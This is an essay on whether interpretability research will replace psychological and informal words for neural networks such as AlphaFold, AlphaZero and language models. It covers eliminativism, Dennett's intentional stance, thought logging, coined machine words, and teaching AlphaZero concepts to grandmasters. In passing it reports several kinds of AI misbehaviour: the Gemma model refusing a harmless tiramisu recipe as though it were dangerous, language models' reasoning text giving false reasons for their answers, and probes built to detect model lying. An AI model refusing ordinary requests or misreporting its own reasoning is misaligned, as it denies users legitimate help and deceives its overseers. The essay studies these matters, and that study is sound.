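Suppose anyone could look up every part of AlphaFold 2 and what it contributes to a prediction. On the temporary-gap view, such a finished account would replace the loose words people now use for these systems. Whether that is right depends on the words. "Black box", "intuition" and "tacit knowledge" mark ignorance of how a system works. "Believes" and "wants" are psychological words that people normally use to explain one another's behavior. "Feature", "circuit" and "contact map" name internal parts of a network or what those parts represent.

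### Words that mark ignorance

Doctors call a disease idiopathic when they don't know its cause, and they drop the word once they find it. Similarly, someone who had learned how AlphaFold 2 works would no longer need to call it a "black box." Opacity is relative to a knower, so the network would still be a black box to a biologist who had not read the explanation, but she could change that by reading it.

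When Hassabis agreed that AlphaFold learns about nature "in an intuitive sense", he was partly admitting that nobody could list the steps. But "intuitive" also describes a way of reaching an answer. A chess player uses intuition when she likes a move at a glance, and calculates when she works through the possible replies. AlphaZero does something like both. Its neural network rates a position and suggests moves in a single pass, and a separate search tries sequences of moves. The difference between intuition and calculation would remain even after someone had explained every weight, so people would still want words for it, though perhaps less human ones.

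Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone can use but can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Most cyclists can't explain how a moving bicycle stays upright, even though physicists can. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 outputs coordinates and confidence scores without giving reasons, and it would still do so after researchers had worked the reasons out. People could still call its knowledge tacit, but they wouldn't mistake that label for an explanation of its predictions.

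### The case for eliminating psychological words

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is raining. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday psychology is a "radically false theory". He expected completed neuroscience to displace it, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. If he was right about people, "believes" is unlikely to last as a description of neural networks.

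Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, based a similar argument on neural networks. Everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate items, each with its own effects, an assumption Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. In their examples, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and Alice may want both to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but there is still a fact about which desire caused her to go to the office.

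They then trained a small network that seems to violate it. The network learned to classify 16 sentences as true or false, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. These inputs fed four hidden units, which passed their values to one output unit. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training data.

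No single part of this network stores the fact that dogs have fur. Many of its 68 connections contribute to any one answer, and each connection contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that fact helped produce a particular answer. They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and many of its weights differed from the first network's. Both networks store the fact about dogs, but their weights have nothing in common that corresponds to it. The researchers argue that if human memory works like this, nobody has beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology describes.

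Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works like this. The argument applies more directly to AI systems, which are networks of this general type. But they admitted that their network might store each fact separately in some way that nobody had noticed, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics had to show that such separate storage was likely.

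Later research has partly shown this for other networks. In superposition, a feature can involve every unit, yet researchers can change it while hardly changing the other features, so being distributed does not rule out propositional modularity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment that comes close to Henry's case. Researchers found the layer of a language model that seemed most important for storing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and adjusted it until the model answered "Rome". The model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the new "belief" was fragile, since the model did not complete the phrase "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions. Language models may therefore have states that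 are separate enough to edit but less well connected than human beliefs.

### Why a word can outlive the discovery of its mechanism

Finding a mechanism does not always eliminate the thing it explains. Physicists once attributed heat to a fluid called caloric, and concluded that there was no such fluid when they learned that heat is molecular motion. But they kept the word "temperature", which they now relate to the average energy of that motion. Similarly, astronomers still believed in planets after Copernicus showed that earlier accounts of them were badly wrong. Ramsey and colleagues give these examples, and admit that deciding whether a new theory eliminates something or only corrects our account of it is a "judgment call" with no general rule.

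Temperature survived because it picks out something that a complete list of molecules would not make obvious. In a simple gas, the average energy of an atom's motion is

E = (3/2)kT,

where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Argon atoms are about ten times as heavy as helium atoms, and at the same temperature they typically move about a third as fast. The two gases have different atoms moving at different speeds, but no heat will flow between them, and anyone who knows that their temperatures are equal can predict this.

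Networks that store the same fact could likewise have no weights in common and still share something at a higher level. Lu and colleagues found an example in folding models when they translated OpenFold's pair vectors into ESMFold's with little more than a rotation and a rescaling. So the two networks that judged sentences about animals have different weights, but this does not show that "stores the fact that dogs have fur" is a useless description.

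Two other replies concern cases in which nobody can reduce the higher level to the lower. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary idea of solid objects, but that this doesn't mean there are no tables or chairs. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* makes a similar point about classical genetics, which biologists have not eliminated although it fails to reduce to molecular genetics. These comparisons show that elimination does not follow automatically, but not that psychological words such as "believes" and "wants" deserve to survive. Biologists kept classical genetics because it made successful predictions, and psychological words would have to help us predict successfully too.

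### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* that psychological words can be useful even when people know a mechanism completely. His example was a chess computer, whose moves one can try to predict in three ways. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the state of the hardware, but this involves so many variables that people rarely do it unless the computer breaks down. From the design stance, one uses the program and assumes that it runs as written. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer wants to win and will choose a good move given the position.

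If you leave your queen undefended, you can predict from the intentional stance that a strong chess program will take it. Someone with the code could reach the same prediction from the design stance, but might have to trace the program through millions of positions. The psychological description is useful here even though the code is fully available.

In *True Believers*, Dennett answers the objection that "wants" is just a convenient shortcut that a fast enough reasoner could do without. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A man phones home to say he is bringing his boss to dinner, and an Earthling who overhears the call predicts that a car with two people in it will soon arrive. The Martians predict the same thing by calculating the paths of all the particles, but they don't see that the car would also have arrived if the man had taken a different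 road or stopped to buy wine. Dennett writes, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that some patterns in human affairs absorb such physical variations, and that we describe these patterns in terms of beliefs and desires.

The Game of Life, a simple computer simulation, has patterns of this kind that are easy to check. Cells on a grid switch on or off at each step by a fixed rule, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. We can therefore predict that a glider with nothing in its way will move 100 squares in 400 steps, without applying the rule. This makes "glider" a useful word even though the rule is complete. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, adds that the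 mechanism underlying such patterns need not be simple. Beliefs and desires are notoriously complex at the lower level, and the reply treats linguistic theory as another high-level account of something messy.

The intentional stance works best for systems that do their task well. For a folding model, it predicts only that the model will output the right structure. That prediction doesn't help when nobody knows the protein's structure, and it is wrong in the cases that most need explaining, such as when AlphaFold 3 leaves ATP in a pocket that should no longer hold it. Psychological words are therefore easier to give up for folding models than for chess programs or for language models that carry out long tasks.

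### Beliefs and goals as a product of interpretability

Chalmers goes further and argues that interpretability research should aim to find beliefs and goals. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because a language model with active features for killing and for humans could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough, because a system might represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group either as a belief or as a goal.

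Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second system would use facts about a network's computation to list its propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The log would have to be selective, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. He expects the project to take decades.

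The idea has a precedent in a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody has those facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network. They still need a theory of which facts make a state a belief about one thing rather than another. On most such theories, the answer depends on the information the state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Probes test for information, and steering tests for use. The charge direction in folding models passes both tests, so it is a good candidate for representing charge.

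Current methods are much better at finding concepts than at finding whole propositions. One exception uses a probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. From a short story, it can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But researchers had to choose the kinds of proposition in advance, and the method does not detect goals. Chalmers points out that the reasoning text many language models now produce often gives false reasons for an answer and leaves out much of what produced it, so it can't simply be treated as a thought log.

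Chalmers argues that beliefs and goals would still help explain a system even if we could predict everything it does from its algorithm. He says that people may be unable to follow an algorithmic explanation, and that it would miss generalisations and fail to give reasons. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often give better predictions, and thinks that different explanations suit different purposes.

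He avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using "generalized" attitudes, which don't require one. In this sense, even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but the word "goal" then tells us less. If a person wants a warm room and the heater breaks, we expect them to look for another heater or a blanket, which we don't expect of a thermostat. Researchers who reported that a language model had a certain goal would still have to establish which of the usual consequences of having that goal followed.

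### Whether researchers know what they are looking for

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that much mechanistic interpretability research relies on concepts that nobody has examined carefully enough. One example is lie detection, where some researchers trained probes to tell from a language model's internal states whether a statement was true, and described the result as extracting the model's "internal belief". Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, objected that a state can carry information about truth without being a belief, because the model might never use that information. Researchers later tested whether models use these states by changing them and checking whether the outputs changed too.

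"Lying" usually means stating something one doesn't believe. A model that writes fiction, plays a role or makes a mistake can output a falsehood without lying. Detecting lies therefore requires knowing what the model believes, and detecting deception requires knowing what it intends. In this case, better methods depend on clearer psychological terms, the reverse of what an eliminativist would expect.

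Williams and colleagues also find that the word "feature" is ambiguous. Sometimes it means a part of the network, such as a direction in its internal states (philosophers call this the vehicle), and sometimes it means what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge (the content). "Contact map" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean a table of which residues touch in a protein or the numbers in a network that carry this information. The distinction matters because a full account of the network could keep one meaning and revise the other. Lu and colleagues' 8-ångström limit for contacts is a convention, and nothing special happens to a protein at that distance. If the network tracks something more gradual, biologists will still need the word "contact" for proteins, but it will be slightly wrong as a description of the network.

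A finished account of a network would still use words for its internal parts, so completing the account would not make all of them unnecessary. Better words could still replace them, as happened when researchers revised the Clock and Pizza explanations of how small networks add. Williams and colleagues doubt that the revisions will lead to a single correct set of terms. Interpretability researchers often speak of finding a network's "true" features, and worry when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several. Biologists face the same situation without worrying, and choose whether to study organs, cells or molecules according to what they want to explain.

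This argument is persuasive about levels, but a decomposition can still be wrong at its own level. For example, an account in which a language model goes directly from Dallas to Austin is false if the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, whatever the account's purpose. But if several levels are useful, mature interpretability may need more words than researchers have now, just as biology needs words for both organs and molecules.

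### Coining words for machine concepts

Understanding AI systems may require words that don't exist yet. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for machines' concepts because people and machines divide up the world differently. A new word would also protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity matched how positive or negative a text was, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has studied.

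One objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer phrase can always describe a new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to having to describe a house every time you want to mention one. If a concept takes 100 words to describe and an explanation uses it 50 times, spelling it out each time takes 5,000 words, while defining a new word once and using it takes about 150. Some explanations that look too long to follow may therefore be short in a better vocabulary. But a new word can't help much if its definition is too long to learn.

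They also tested a way of adding words to a language model's vocabulary. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new word to Google's Gemma model and trained only that word's numbers. Each training example was a request containing the new word, with one preferred answer and one rejected answer.

In the first experiment, the new word stood for "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits on the test requests with the ordinary word, but did so much more often with the new one. The researchers meant the second word to produce more varied answers, and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% even after 100 tries. The second word made its guesses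 much more varied and greatly increased its chance of success.

The researchers used both of these words to teach a human concept to a machine. Only the third experiment was meant to teach humans a machine's concept. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Answers to requests for something "extremely good_M" averaged 3.8, against 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused to give one, as if the request were dangerous.

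This is a modest result for understanding machines. The researchers learned that Gemma gives low scores to refusals, which they could say in ordinary English and could have found by reading the scores. The method gives people a coined word they can use to control the model, but they still have to work out what the word means. The result doesn't show that Gemma has a concept that people lack.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

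Chess provides better evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although the network was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) went further in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* and looked for concepts that people did not already have. The team included Hassabis and Been Kim, a co-author of the paper about coined words.

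They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences that it had considered. For each comparison, they looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, along which the preferred sequence scored higher at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal states after t moves of the preferred sequence and the worse one. A direction that satisfies this condition may represent a reason for the plan. The team looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

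The team discarded most of the directions, keeping only those that were teachable and novel. To test whether a direction was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the relevant moves, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it chose better moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To select for novelty, they required that a direction be easier to reconstruct from the network's states in AlphaZero's games than from its states in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

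Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each got three or four concepts that the others did not. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

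| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore no more than about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck alone, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies.

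The larger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for unusual ideas. They did use a control when they taught concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, comparing the results with training on random positions. For the grandmasters, a second group could have studied the same number of AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts. The study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

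One of the concepts shows how hard such ideas are to name. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, then later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, that trades 9 points for 6, and the benefit comes only gradually. Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move followed by a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues say it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. But the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. If that reflects real learning, the grandmaster learned something from the network that no one could state.

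This counts against the idea that a concept people lack must be "permanently unknowable". People may be able to learn a concept from examples before they have a word for it, as children do with most words. However, the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since the team selected teachable ones. The high rejection rate doesn't show that people couldn't learn the rest either, because many of the rejected directions may have represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in the world, so most people may not be able to learn what they could.

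### What the names of folding features show

Liu and colleagues' automatic labels for ESMFold's features consist of familiar biochemical terms, which might suggest that folding models need fewer new words than AlphaZero. The network may share our concepts, which would not be surprising, since charge and distance matter for a protein's shape no matter who or what predicts it. Or the labels may be familiar because the labelling model tends to pick the nearest familiar name. We can't tell from the labels alone which explanation is right, because either would produce familiar labels.

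Experiments can distinguish a named property from the properties that usually accompany it by using cases where one occurs without the others. Liu and colleagues' detector of sugar-attachment sites failed such a test because it was mostly detecting asparagine. The charge direction passed one in which researchers gave both strands of a hairpin the same charge, so "charge" is a well-supported name for at least much of what that direction represents. Few of the thousands of labelled features have been tested this way.

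For the others, the advice of Hewitt and colleagues seems sensible. Feature 9 in Biohub's protein language model marks several apparently unrelated patterns. Calling it a collagen feature, after the strongest of them, would hide the other patterns, while a neutral name would leave open whether they have something in common. Researchers could then use Schut and colleagues' method, showing biochemists proteins in which the feature is active alongside similar ones in which it is not, and testing whether they can predict where it will be active in new proteins. A second group would study a feature with shuffled examples, a kind of control the chess study lacked. Unlike the grandmasters, the biochemists could also test in the laboratory whether a concept they had learned corresponds to anything in real proteins.
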